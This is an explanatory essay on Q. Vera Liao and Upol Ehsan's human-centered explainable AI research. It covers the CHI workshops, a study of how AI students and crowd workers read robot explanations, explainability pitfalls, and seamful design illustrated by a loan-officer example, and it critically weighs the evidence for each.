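# Q. Vera Liao and Upol Ehsan on who needs AI explanations and on showing users an AI system's limits

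## Explainable AI, its human-centered critics and the CHI workshops

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the decisions and behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Much of this research develops algorithms that show which parts of an input drove a model's output. Q. Vera Liao and Upol Ehsan, who work in human-computer interaction (HCI), think this covers only part of the problem. With several co-authors, they have argued that the same explanation affects different people differently, and that users should know where a system's design does not fit the setting in which they use it. Their approach, called human-centered XAI (HCXAI), starts from the needs, knowledge and working conditions of the people who receive explanations.

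A bank might run a loan applicant's details through a model and refuse the loan because the score is below the bank's cut-off. Next to the refusal, the screen lists the factors that affected the score: high debt relative to income counted most against the applicant, then a short credit history, while a steady job counted in their favour. This list is an algorithmic explanation, an account of how the model reached its output. A University of Cambridge (2025) lecture on XAI calls this kind of explanation "local" because it covers a single decision, and calls explanations of the whole model "global".

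If the model is a plain weighted sum, the list can be exact, because the score is the total of each feature's value multiplied by its weight. A large neural network has no single weight per feature, so researchers explain its outputs after the fact. LIME, a well-known method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The list on the screen shows the weights from that fitted sum.

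### The case for explaining the algorithm

On the algorithm-centred view, an explanation should faithfully report what the model computed. Suppose the list puts debt first when the score depended mainly on the applicant's postcode. However clearly the list was worded, the applicant would pay off a debt for nothing, and the bank's developers would miss what may be discrimination by neighbourhood.

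One can also check faithfulness by lowering the debt figure, running the model again and seeing whether the score rises as the list implies. The AI community has quantified this sort of test. In *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Mara and colleagues mention fidelity (how closely the explanation matches the model), completeness (how much of the model's behaviour it covers), stability (whether near-identical cases get near-identical explanations) and compactness. Asking users whether they like an explanation cannot replace these measures, because someone who has never looked inside the model cannot tell a true account from one that is only plausible.

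The University of Cambridge lecture lists debugging, bias detection and recourse as reasons for understanding a model. Debugging and bias detection fall mostly to the people who build or audit the system, and they need to see its actual computation. Recourse, the applicant's means of getting a different decision, also depends on knowing the true reasons for the original one.

### "Explainable to whom?"

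The human-centered critics do not dispute any of this, but they argue that it is not enough. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2022), Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues complained that developers tend to design explanations for users like themselves. A ranked list of features suits a data scientist looking for a bug, but the refused applicant wants to know what to change and how long it will take, and the loan officer wants to know whether to overrule the score.

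Even a perfect explanation of the model's computation would leave out much of what these people need to know, such as whether the income figure was out of date, whether the officer may overrule the score, and who is responsible if the officer does so and the borrower defaults.

Ehsan and his doctoral adviser Mark Riedl named the approach at Georgia Tech. In *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), they started from the question "explainable to whom?" A self-driving car's engineer and its passenger may want different things from an explanation. What the explanation has to contain, what data researchers should collect for it, and how best to word the reasons therefore depend on who the person is.

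Their case study used the video game *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They trained an agent to play it and a translation network to turn the agent's situation and move into a sentence a human player might say aloud. In the first round, 12 players talked through their moves and supplied 225 pairs of action and reason. The researchers used these to build a grammar that generated more. Then 53 people watched videos of three agents with different styles of explanation and ranked the network's sentences as the most satisfying. In the second round, 60 players supplied over 2,000 pairs, and the researchers used no synthetic sentences.

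That second round also compared two versions of the generator. One received only the seven-by-seven patch of screen around the frog, which the agent also used to choose its moves. The other received the whole screen, including things that had played no part in the choice, and the researchers expected it to produce detailed rationales. Viewers preferred detailed rationales when the context allowed, because these helped them form a stable picture of how the agent behaved.

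Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that their method gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision-making in exchange for speed, and people in these studies tended to prefer the style that could cite facts the agent had never used. This gives advocates of algorithmic explanation a strong argument. The studies measured people's confidence in the agent, how understandable and human-like they found the explanations, and whether they thought the explanations justified the move. The results show that non-experts find such explanations satisfying, but not that anyone became better at predicting the agent's next move or catching its mistakes.

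The paper's larger proposal does not depend on the frog example. Ehsan and Riedl want designers to keep asking what their usual methods leave out, a habit they take from the AI researcher Phil Agre, who called it critical technical practice. They also want to involve users in design and to stop treating one person using one machine as the standard case.

In *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, published in The Gradient, Ehsan gives an example from a consulting job. A technology company had built an AI system to help security analysts manage firewalls, in particular the open ports that people forget to close. The system was accurate and came with technical explanations, but almost nobody used it. The team's director assumed that they needed better models and better-worded explanations. Ehsan interviewed and observed the analysts and found that they were worried about blame. An analyst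 might lose their job if a recommendation was wrong, and the analysts had no legitimate way to contest the system, so the safe choice was to ignore it. They wanted to see how their colleagues had handled similar recommendations.

Ehsan, Liao and others set out the idea of social transparency in the 2021 paper *Expanding Explainability*. A socially transparent system shows the model's technical explanation along with who did what with earlier recommendations, when, and why. For example, a loan officer might learn that a colleague overruled a similar refusal last month because the applicant had just changed jobs, which a list of features would not show.

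According to The Gradient essay, engagement "shot through the roof" once the company had a version of this. Ehsan gives no figures or comparison group, and he is describing his own intervention, so his explanation of the problem is more convincing than his evidence that the solution worked. The analysts had a sensible reason to ignore the system, and more detail about the algorithm could not have addressed it. The essay is less fair to the other side. Ehsan attacks the "myth" that "If you can just open the black box, everything else will be fine," but the case for algorithmic explanation requires only that a faithful account be necessary, not sufficient, and the firewall story doesn't refute that.

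### Liao and Ehsan

Ehsan is now an assistant professor in the Khoury College of Computer Sciences in Boston. He earned degrees in philosophy and physics-engineering before his doctorate in computer science, according to Northeastern University's page *Upol Ehsan*.

Liao trained in human-computer interaction and has spent most of her career in industrial research. At IBM her work contributed to AI Explainability 360, a toolkit of explanation algorithms. She then moved to Microsoft Research, where she was in the fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics group. She is now an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan, which announced her move from Microsoft in *CSE welcomes six new faculty*. Her Michigan profile, *Q. Vera Liao*, presents explanation as one of several routes to transparency, along with communicating uncertainty and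 risk and evaluating systems soundly. The purposes it gives include human oversight, control and appropriate trust.

Liao is less combative than Ehsan when she speaks for herself. In the abstract of a talk, *Human-Centered Explainable AI*, she called explainability "an inherently human-centric property" and also credited the technical field with a vast collection of algorithms. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, which she wrote with Kush Varshney of IBM, describes how the audience for explanations changed. Data scientists first asked for them to understand the models they were developing, but by 2021 explainability had become a requirement for people to trust and adopt AI.

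Her slides for another talk, *Questioning the AI*, contain two definitions of XAI. The narrow one covers techniques that make a model's decisions understandable, and the broader one covers everything that makes AI understandable, including its data, functions and performance. Under the narrow definition, the bank's list of features may be a complete explanation, while under the broad one the applicant could also ask where the training data came from and how often the model is wrong. In a version of the slides covering her work from 2018 to 2020, Liao attributes the broader definition to practitioners. She describes HCI research as "bridging work" that turns new techniques into tools and guidelines for product teams and finds gaps in those techniques along the way. In this view, designers work with the algorithms, so nobody has to choose between the two camps.

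Liao discussed many of these topics with the interviewer Daniel Bashir in The Gradient Podcast's *Vera Liao* (2023). They considered whether explainability is a "separate concern" from core AI research, how it differs from interpretability and transparency, and what social transparency adds. They then discussed the pitfalls of existing methods, ideal and real users, and "seamful" systems, which deliberately show some of their gaps. They ended with transparency for large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

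### The workshops

Researchers who take this approach meet at CHI, the main annual conference on human-computer interaction. Ehsan has been the lead organizer of a workshop on human-centered XAI there every year since 2021, and Liao helped organize the first two.

| Year | Theme | Organizers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Putting human-centered perspectives into practice | Upol Ehsan, Q. Vera Liao, Martina Mara, Mark Riedl, Andreas Riener, Marc Streit, Sandra Wachter, Philipp Wintersberger |
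| 2022 | Beyond opening the black box | Ehsan, Wintersberger, Liao, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Carina Manger, Hal Daumé III, Riener, Riedl |
| 2023 | Coming of age | Ehsan, Wintersberger, Watkins, Manger, Gonzalo Ramos, Justin Weisz, Daumé, Riener, Riedl |
| 2024 | Large language models | Ehsan, Watkins, Wintersberger, Manger, Sunnie Kim, Niels van Berkel, Riener, Riedl |
| 2025 | Civic AI, hallucinations, audits and policy, the Global South | Ehsan, Watkins, Wintersberger, Manger, Nina Hubig, Saiph Savage, Weisz, Riener |
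| 2026 | AI agents | Ehsan, Amal Alabdulkarim, Kenneth Holstein, Min Kyung Lee, Riener, Weisz |

Ehsan and colleagues expected about 30 participants at the first workshop and set a limit of 40, but more than 100 people from over 14 countries attended. The organizers accepted 24 of more than 50 submissions. In the proposal, they asked who needs explanations, why, and in which settings, and called for guidelines and evaluation methods that others could use. They also warned about over-trust, meaning reliance on a system beyond what its reliability warrants, and wrote that some scepticism may be more useful than unlimited trust where safety is at stake.

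In 2022, Ehsan and colleagues gave more attention to harm. They asked how to stop companies from weaponizing explanations, for instance to induce over-trust, and what to do about explanations that mislead people unintentionally. They also raised the issue of timing. A physician may need one explanation during a stressful shift and a different one when reviewing the system on a quiet afternoon, yet most systems provide an explanation with the decision or shortly after it.

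The first two workshops together drew over 220 participants and more than 110 submissions, which is good evidence that many researchers share the complaint about algorithm-centered work. These figures don't measure whether human-centered explanations serve people better.

In 2023 the organizers wanted to move from describing problems to fixing them. They asked how to build explanations that are hard to use as dark patterns, interface tricks that steer people against their own interests. They also asked whether the community should have its own conference.

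After that, changes in AI set much of the agenda. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2024) asked whether "opening the black box" was still a realistic goal for large language models. In *New Frontiers of Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2025) proposed four topics: public participation in explaining civic AI, benchmarks for dealing with false statements by language models, links to auditing and public policy, and better representation of the Global South. The sixth workshop, scheduled for 13 April at CHI 2026, turned to AI agents, whose chains of actions are harder to explain than a single output.

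Only Ehsan and Riener are listed as organizers in all six years. Liao is not listed from 2023 onwards, so she is not responsible for the later agendas. She kept working with Ehsan, though, and both of their main joint studies came out in 2024.

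## How people with and without AI training read the same explanations

In *The Who in XAI*, the first of these studies, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) addressed the question "explainable to whom?" by showing the same three kinds of explanation to AI students and to people who knew nothing about AI. Liao was one of the seven authors, and a preprint had been available since 2021.

Liao and Ehsan worried about what they call the creator-consumer gap, the difference between how developers expect people to read an explanation and how people actually read it. Developers usually have AI training that their users lack. If that training changes how people read an explanation, developers can't test it by asking other developers whether it makes sense.

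### Three robots, two groups

Participants imagined being space explorers stuck under a protective dome on another planet. Their food was in a depot they could not reach, and robots had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch it. The explorers could watch the robots but not steer them, which the researchers hoped would make them feel more dependent. Each participant watched six videos, which showed each of the three robots succeeding and failing.

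The robots ran on the same algorithm and made exactly the same moves. Only the text beside them differed:

- The reasons robot came with sentences in the style of a person thinking aloud, for instance about having to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- The statements robot came with a bare announcement of each move, such as "I will move right".
- The numbers robot came with five unlabelled numbers.

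A neural network wrote the reasons, much as in the *Frogger* work, so they were not taken directly from the robot's computation. The researchers intended only the reasons as justifications and included the statements and the numbers as baselines.

The AI group was 96 undergraduates taking an AI course at a large public US university. They had already sat exams on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method the robots used. The other group was 83 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone took a test with two questions on programming and three on AI. Students needed at least four correct answers, while workers could have no more than one and had to report no knowledge of AI or programming. The students averaged 4.73 and the workers 0.91. All participants were adults aged 25 or younger, and the groups did not differ significantly in age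 or level of education.

After the videos, participants ranked the three robots, without ties, on five measures: their confidence in the robot's ability, its intelligence, its understandability, its friendliness, and their willingness to give it a second chance after a failure. They also had to explain each ranking in writing.

### What the numbers meant

The five numbers were Q-values. The robots had learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each cell holds an estimate of how much reward will follow if the robot takes that action in that situation. After training, the robot looks up its situation and takes the action with the highest value.

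Suppose a robot at the edge of the boulder field has this row (the numbers are invented): stand still 4.1, move right 3.75, move up −2.0, move left −8.5, move down −9.0. The robot stands still. Someone who knows which number belongs to which action can see that moving right was a close second and that moving left or down would have been terrible. The researchers showed participants the numbers without naming the actions or saying what the numbers were.

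The labels would still not have told anyone why moving left is terrible. During training, the algorithm adjusts a cell after each move by a simple rule:

new value = old value + step size × (reward + discount × best value in the next situation − old value)

Suppose the cell for moving right held 3.0, the move earned no immediate reward, and the best value in the next situation was 5.0. With a step size of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9, the new value is 3.0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5.0 − 3.0) = 3.75. The table stores only the resulting number, so a value of −8.5 could come from a boulder about to hit the robot or from a path that ends in lava several moves later.

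### The rankings

The table shows how each group ranked the robots, based on the study's pairwise tests. "Level" means the tests found no significant difference.

| Dimension | AI students | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Reasons first; statements and numbers level | Reasons and statements level; numbers last |
| Intelligence | Reasons, numbers, statements | All three level |
| Understandability | Reasons, statements, numbers | Reasons and statements level; numbers last |
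| Friendliness | Reasons, statements, numbers | Reasons, statements, numbers |
| Second chance | Reasons first; statements and numbers level | Reasons and statements level; numbers last |

With both groups and all five dimensions pooled, the odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as high for reasons as for statements, and 2.66 times as high for statements as for numbers. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by 5.5 would raise a 50% chance to about 85%.

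Ehsan and colleagues then compared the groups and found that the crowd workers' odds of ranking the statements higher were 1.986 times the students'. For the numbers, the ratio was 0.465, so the students' odds were 2.15 times the workers'. The groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the reasons. Because ties were not allowed, one robot could move up only if another moved down, so the results for statements and numbers are partly the same result counted twice. Each person also supplied 15 ranks that depend on one another, which an ordinary regression does not account for. The ratios are therefore a better guide to the direction of the difference than to its exact size.

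The crowd workers probably also preferred a robot's reasons to its statements, though less decisively than the students did. One test found no significant preference between the two on four of the five dimensions, but the regressions in the paper's appendix show the workers ranking reasons above statements on intelligence, understandability and second chance.

Intelligence is the only dimension on which the students ranked the numbers above the statements, and the authors emphasize this because the same students found the numbers harder to understand. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how high they ranked the numbers on intelligence, though the students ranked the statements lower. The students' order may therefore reflect a low opinion of a robot that merely announced its moves as much as any special admiration for numbers.

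### Trust in numbers nobody had explained

The written answers are better evidence that people read too much into the numbers. Two of the authors coded them and concluded that both groups had "unwarranted faith in numbers", but for different reasons.

Many students took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was at work. One wrote that the robot that showed numbers had visible calculations behind its moves, but admitted to not understanding them. Another thought this robot "should theoretically succeed more than the others". This was wrong because all three robots made the same moves, and it is a clear case of misplaced trust.

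Some crowd workers were impressed by the numbers because they could not understand them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others thought of numbers as precise and words as subjective, so they concluded that a machine that used only numbers must be smarter.

The researchers attribute both reactions to mental shortcuts, drawing on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. In their view, the students' coursework had taught them to associate mathematics with logic, and the workers associated what they could not follow with higher intelligence. This is plausible, but the researchers did not observe anyone's thinking. People wrote their answers after ranking the robots, and may have been justifying a choice they had already made. The researchers call their list of shortcuts a starting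 point.

Each group also found uses for the explanations that the designers had not planned, which the authors call appropriation. The students wanted to diagnose faults. One thought the numbers contained information for debugging the robot, and another said it would be possible to get something out of the patterns with pen and paper. The crowd workers liked the statements because they could confirm that the robot moved as described, for example by going right. Some also took the short, businesslike wording as a sign that the robot knew what it was doing.

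The confirmation meant very little because each move triggered a pre-written phrase. The text would have matched the move even if the robot had been driving into the lava.

The students' hopes of using the numbers for diagnosis were fairly reasonable. A few of them worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number, and one guessed correctly that the numbers had to do with utility and reward. Q-values don't show a developer why an action scored badly, but they can show where in the course a bad action scored best, which is a reasonable place to start looking for a fault. Ehsan and colleagues grant that the values have some explanatory power. Several of the students they quote also qualified their hopes, saying the numbers would be useful if they could find out what they meant. "Unwarranted" describes these students less well than it describes the one who expected the numbers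 robot to succeed more often. The paper reports how common each view was in words like "many" and "a small minority", so it is unclear how the 96 students divided.

The winning robot's sentences imitated human reasoning, while the numbers, which came last overall, were the values that decided every move. If it is a problem that people trust numbers they can't interpret, it should also be a problem that they trust fluent reasons the robot never used. The authors discuss this second problem much less. They do warn against using such reasons everywhere, and recommend them for people who want to know what a system is trying to do, not for people who have to debug it. For debugging, they suggest a hybrid in which the user can expand each sentence to see the Q-values behind it.

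### Was it the AI training?

The groups differed in more than AI training, although the paper's title says that AI background "shapes" perceptions. The crowd workers were required to have no programming knowledge, so the study compares people who have learned both programming and AI with people who have learned neither. Someone who could program but had not studied AI would have fitted into neither group. The students also came from one course at one university, while the workers did online tasks for money.

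Ehsan and colleagues wanted two groups that were as far apart as possible, as a baseline for finer comparisons later. They defend the choice of students by arguing that professional habits begin in training, and they point out that the course used a textbook adopted at over 1,500 schools. They consider crowd workers a fair stand-in for consumers, whereas students of other subjects would represent only some consumers. These are decent reasons for the design, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI courses from that of programming, mathematics or being the kind of person who signs up for an AI course.

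Nobody was randomly assigned to a group either, which the paper lists as a limitation. It also acknowledges that familiarity with technology and prior use of AI could have influenced the results, and calls for randomized trials. Researchers could, for example, teach a random half of a group of newcomers how Q-learning works, then show everyone the robots. The data are also dated in one respect, since they come from before most people had used a chatbot.

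The robot that gave reasons also wrote longer and more varied messages, including jokes such as "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!" Participants said it was like talking to a friend, and some rooted for it. This makes its lead on friendliness unsurprising, and the same charm may have helped it on confidence and second chance. Ehsan and colleagues credit its "command of language", by which they mean both depth of reasoning and variety of style, but the effects of the two can't be separated in their design. It would have helped to add one robot that gave reasons drily and another that chatted cheerfully without giving reasons. They acknowledge that their three types of explanation do not include every possible type.

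Participants ranked the three robots but never had to decide whether to follow a robot's advice, and a bad choice could not have harmed them. Ties were not allowed, so even someone who thought all three robots equally capable had to put one first. "Over-trust" is therefore a strong word for the ranking results. The authors describe the study as a controlled first step and ask readers to consider whether its findings transfer to a particular setting instead of assuming that they generalize. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) was less careful, describing students as experts and their rankings as reliance. Later researchers have used finer grades of AI literacy, as in *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), or recorded whether people change their decisions, as in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025).

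The evidence supports only the fairly modest conclusion that two groups who saw the same behaviour and text differed in what they valued and why. A developer who showed the numbers only to colleagues would have learned little about how the crowd workers would respond to them. It is still unclear whether AI courses caused the difference.

### Explainability pitfalls

The researchers had not meant the numbers to impress anyone. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) introduced the term "explainability pitfall" for an unintended harmful effect of an explanation. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainability pitfalls*, develop the idea with the numbers robot as their case study. They contrast pitfalls with dark patterns, which are deliberate. A pitfall can become a dark pattern if, for example, a company that knows engineers are impressed by numbers displays made-up ones to win their trust.

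The distinction is useful because a rule against deception would not cover pitfalls. Ehsan and Riedl don't accept good intentions as an excuse, and they point out that a pitfall may only appear once people use the explanation and react in ways the designer did not expect. On this view, a team has to test explanations on the people who will receive them, even if the explanations are faithful to the model.

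But the case study is thin evidence of harm. Ehsan and Riedl count misplaced trust as a harmful effect in itself, and the study has some examples of that. They acknowledge that a pitfall doesn't guarantee later harm, and that they can't yet predict when an explanation will cause it. Their retelling also makes the students seem more impressed by the least understandable robot than they were. Ehsan and Riedl say the students judged that robot "more intelligent", but leave out that the students judged the reasons robot more intelligent still.

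Most of the remedies the two papers propose aim to slow people down. Ehsan and colleagues suggest prompts or short delays at the moment of decision, and explanations that combine words with numbers so that each exposes the other's limits. They would also train people in advance, by showing AI students cases in which the robot's numbers are faulty and showing people without AI training that indecipherable numbers can be gibberish. Ehsan and Riedl add what-if questions about the system's output, and "pitfall literacy" programmes for designers and users.

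The study tested none of these. The authors recognize that people become less satisfied with a system when they are made to slow down and think hard about every explanation. A loan officer with forty applications may start clicking past the prompts. The authors want a balance between fast and slow thinking but don't say what that balance is.

They propose that universities add courses such as critical data studies and human-centered data science to AI degrees, so that future developers learn to question their faith in numbers and to think about users unlike themselves. These courses might do less if the students' reactions reflect the sort of person who chooses to study AI rather than the training they receive. They also suggest seamful design, which in this case would mean telling the students outright how little a Q-value can explain.

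## Telling users where an AI system does not fit its setting

Seamful design began as a correction to seamless design, which makes a system effortless to use by hiding its workings and gaps. There is a good case for hiding them. Mark Weiser started a line of work at the Xerox PARC laboratory on ubiquitous computing, in which people use many small computers spread around them. In *The World is Not a Desktop*, Weiser (1993) argued that a good tool is invisible, meaning that people attend to the task and not the tool. Someone wearing glasses looks at the world, and a blind man tapping a cane feels the street. A loan officer with a queue of applicants has the same reason to prefer one clear recommendation to a page of caveats.

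Yet Weiser (1994), in *Building Invisible Interfaces*, called "seamless" a misleading concept and set the goal of "seamful systems, with beautiful seams". He still favoured invisibility, since the same slides recommend technology that stays out of the way. He complained that designers were making everything the same, which is easy, instead of letting each thing be itself alongside the others. Chalmers and MacColl, in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, recount his example of combining a paint program with a text editor. A seamless combination forced people to work with one or the other. A seamful one would let them paint some letters with a brush, use the editor to search and replace the painted letters, then put a colour wash over the result.

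Matthew Chalmers and Ian MacColl, at the University of Glasgow, extended the idea to the physical limits of a system. A mobile phone shows its signal strength, so a caller with one bar can walk to the window. It doesn't normally show when it passes from one mast to another, because few callers could use that information. Chalmers and MacColl also describe a chase game in which runners in the streets of Sheffield pursued online players across a shared map. The GPS errors averaged about 12 metres. By the second day the runners had learned where the GPS was good and waited to ambush players there. This was a case of appropriation, because the designers had not planned it.

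A later Glasgow game, Treasure, made the gaps part of the design. In *Picking Pockets on the Lawn*, Barkhuus, Chalmers and colleagues describe how players picked up virtual coins that often lay outside a Wi-Fi network and had to get back inside to bank them. As they ran about, their handheld computers coloured a map green, yellow or red according to the signal. Experienced teams generally beat beginners, though they had also had more practice at stealing coins. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, explain seamful design with a similar map, of the Wi-Fi dead zones in a house. The map doesn't improve the signal, but it shows the people who live there where not to take a video call.

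Inman and Ribes, whose 2019 work Liao and Ehsan draw on heavily, reject the idea that seamless and seamful design are rivals. *PatchLens* (2026) summarizes their reason, which is that no system reveals everything, so a designer always has to choose what to show and what to hide. Seamful design means making that choice deliberately, considering what the user will do next.

### What counts as a seam in an AI system

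Some researchers had already suggested applying this idea to AI. *Explainability Pitfalls* proposed explanations that show helpful details and hide distracting ones. *Sensible AI* (2022) warned that effortless interfaces can lead people to use a model's output without enough thought, and suggested showing doctors similar cases with different diagnoses alongside a predicted diagnosis. Neither proposal settled what a seam in an AI system is or how to find one.

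*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022; final version published 2024) addresses both problems. It defines a seam as a mismatch between what an AI system's designers and developers assumed and the reality where the system is used. For example, a hospital in South Asia might use a model whose developers had only North American data. A bad treatment plan that results from this seam is a breakdown, a way the system can fail in use.

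In their main example, Nadia, a senior loan officer at a bank, uses a system that recommends whether to lend. It recommends against lending to Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. She checks the list of features behind the recommendation and finds nothing wrong. But the bank last updated the system in 2020, when an applicant could have no more than three active loans. The rules changed in 2021 to allow five. Ahmed has four, and the old limit triggered the recommendation. If Nadia knew about the mismatch, she would have grounds to send the application for manual review.

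The feature list explains why the model refused Ahmed. Ehsan and colleagues think that knowledge of the seam answers a "why not" question by explaining why the system could not take something into account. Here, the system could not apply the new limit because nobody had updated it. This is a different kind of understanding because it concerns something missing from the computation.

A better algorithmic explanation might still have helped Nadia. Some methods look for the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision, and one of these could have shown that Ahmed would have passed with three loans. An officer who remembered the 2021 rules might then have spotted the error. The example therefore makes a weaker case for going beyond algorithmic explanation than it appears to. The case for seams is stronger when no analysis of Ahmed's application could reveal the missing fact,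 such as a bias among the people who labelled the training data.

Ehsan and colleagues want teams to fix the mismatches they can and to show users the ones they can't fix, or can't fix yet. Changing the three to a five would fix the bank's mismatch, but regulation, for example, may prevent a bank from changing a model whenever its policies change, and in the meantime Nadia has to decide about Ahmed.

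### Finding the seams and choosing which to show

Ehsan and colleagues devised a process for finding such mismatches, ideally before anyone is denied a loan because of them. They refined it in four focus groups with 11 practitioners and researchers, followed by four pilot studies.

A team begins by imagining a breakdown. At the bank, this could be an officer accepting a refusal that the current rules don't support. The authors advise teams to consider different users, not just an ideal one, so their scenario includes a junior officer called Marco. Nadia knows Ahmed's record and finds the refusal odd, but Marco might have no reason to question it.

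The team then asks how it could cause the breakdown on purpose. This step comes from Anticipatory Failure Determination, a method that engineers use in high-stakes fields such as nuclear power. Causing one particular failure is a more definite task than preventing everything that might go wrong. Someone who wanted Nadia to accept a wrong refusal could leave an old lending rule in the system without telling the officers, and show a sensible-looking list of reasons on the screen.

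Next, the team searches six stages of the system's life for places where the same thing could happen by accident. It writes down each mismatch as an expectation and a reality. The table lists mismatches for the bank. The example in the last row comes from the paper, and the other rows are invented.

| Stage | Expectation | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and creation | Past loans represent today's applicants | The records include few people with more than three loans |
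| Model training | A fourth loan is a sign of trouble | Many reliable customers now have four |
| Model testing | Test cases resemble future applications | All the test cases date from before 2021 |
| Data inputs in deployment | Applicants' files are up to date | A loan that the applicant has repaid still counts as active |
| Use of outputs | Officers check doubtful refusals | Busy officers accept them |
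| Updates and maintenance | Applicants may have at most three active loans | Since 2021 the rules have allowed five |

*PatchLens* points out that this approach places seams across the system's lifecycle rather than inside the model. Half of the stages, including officers' use of the output, come after deployment. The expectation-and-reality format is meant to help the reader of the seam, and in the pilots it made the seams more consistent and easier to act on.

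A team working in 2020 could not have written the last row, because nobody yet knew the new limit. It could only have warned that the rules might change before the next update, which would have helped Nadia much less. Ehsan and colleagues present their early search for seams as an advance on older seamful design, which dealt with seams after a system was in use. They also recommend repeating the process after deployment, perhaps every quarter, and in their own example the repeat, rather than the early search, would have caught the problem.

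Finally, the team decides which seams to show. It puts the chosen ones on a "Reflection Card", which designers can build into the system's interface. A seam belongs there only if it supports user agency, the user's ability to act on, contest or adapt the system's output. The authors divide this into three goals:

- **Actionability:** the seam helps the user take informed action on the recommendation. Nadia can order a manual review.
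- **Contestability:** the seam gives the user a justification for saying no to the system. Nadia can point to the 2021 rules if her manager asks why she overruled it.
- **Appropriation:** the seam helps the user adapt the output in a way the designers did not intend. Nadia could disregard the refusal but use the list of features as a checklist for her own review.

A seam qualifies to be shown if it serves at least one of these goals, so the outdated limit easily qualifies. The team would probably keep the row about test cases hidden, because it wouldn't help Nadia do anything more about Ahmed. If too many seams qualify, the team can rank them by how many goals they serve, or by how well they fit the organization's values or business goals.

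The user here is the loan officer. According to a footnote in the paper, the seams should help the officer decide, and the applicant is not the user. Contestability therefore means that Nadia can dispute the software's recommendation, not that Ahmed can dispute the bank's decision. The last row of the table could help him in an appeal, but nothing in the process shows it to him, so he depends on Nadia to read the card and act on it.

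Appropriation also looks riskier in a bank than in a street game. One loan officer in the study said that an officer who knew about a mismatch in how the system handled race could "fiddle with the input to produce fairer decisions". The motive is decent, but an auditor would probably call this falsifying an application. Chalmers and MacColl cautioned that supporting appropriation may be a bad choice where consistency matters for legal or medical reasons. Lending is surely such an area. *Seamful XAI* does not say where adapting an output should stop.

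### The study

Ehsan and colleagues chose 43 of the 258 people who had signed up and tried the process with them. The participants included data scientists, designers, product managers, researchers and specialists in AI ethics. Five were loan officers, and four were data scientists who worked on lending. Only one participant knew anything about seamful design beforehand.

The sessions took place by video call and lasted 65 minutes on average. Participants watched an introduction to Nadia, Ahmed and the idea of a seam, and saw a worked example. They then worked through the process on a shared online whiteboard with a researcher guiding them. The researchers told them to treat space on the card as scarce and include only seams they could justify. Afterwards, participants applied the idea to a product from their own work and discussed how it had gone.

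Together the participants wrote 85 seams and chose 47 to show. Of the 47, 35 came from the three deployment stages, including 23 from the use of the system's output. Seventeen participants worked on over-reliance on AI, including the loss of human skills, making it the most frequently chosen breakdown. These results fit the researchers' view that much of what goes wrong with an AI system happens outside the model. But the researchers had put sample breakdowns and seams on the whiteboard, and had reserved half the stages for deployment because they expected most seams to appear there. The counts therefore reflect how people filled in this whiteboard more than how often AI systems fail in each way.

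When filtering, participants left out 38 of the seams they had written. Several said other methods for anticipating harm lacked this step and had left them with a long list of dangers and no idea what to do about them. Participants also enjoyed playing the villain, and one industry researcher said it was a relief not to have to be one of the good guys for once.

Every participant applied the idea to another product, some in more depth than others. One described an airline pricing system that went wrong during the pandemic. If travel agents had known that its model relied on data from before Covid, they might have neither trusted it blindly nor rejected it outright. Another participant discussed a system for allocating international aid. Its developers had removed race from the data and expected the system to be fair, but the model used ZIP codes and discriminated anyway. It is easy to state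 what the developers expected and what happened, whereas a list of features with ZIP code near the top might not have alarmed anyone who didn't know that ZIP codes can stand in for race.

A data scientist said that for people who build models, "the AI isn't the black box", but everything around it is, including how the conditions of data collection affect performance. If so, seams could also help model builders, whom algorithmic explanations already serve best.

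Participants had two main worries about using the process in a real company. Some found it hard at first to describe a seam so that another person could act on it, though the expectation-and-reality format helped them do it. The more serious worry was that teams have conflicting incentives. A product team's plan for selling a system may clash with the AI ethics team's priorities, and one participant asked who would win. Others suggested that the teams agree on their goals before they start, which is sensible but may not be enough. By writing a card about the outdated loan limit, a team would admit that the bank's software applies the wrong rules, and a team with sales targets has an obvious reason to leave that card out. Because the process allows teams to hide seams, an outsider would struggle to tell whether a team had hidden one for the user's benefit or to protect the company.

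They also wanted to know how much each seam matters. One user researcher imagined seeing that one seam affected 35% of the system's decisions and another only 10%, and called this "a killer feature". The bank could get such a figure for the loan limit by rerunning a year's refusals with the limit set to five and counting how many changed. This would require access to the model, so the human-centered approach would again depend on technical work. It's harder to see how anyone could put a percentage on officers being too busy to check. But without a rough figure, Nadia can't tell whether a warning on the card applies to one refusal in three or one in a thousand.

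Participants also wanted each seam to come with a recommended action, particularly for inexperienced officers, and they wanted a collection of seams that a whole organization could draw on. Some pointed out that technology companies already write documents about their systems' limitations, which would be an easy place to start.

### What the study tested

The study showed that people could use the process with a facilitator, a worked example and about an hour. Participants predicted that seams would help people know when to trust an AI system, but the study did not test this or whether users then make better decisions. No loan officer judged one set of applications with the card and another without it, and nobody used a working system that displayed seams.

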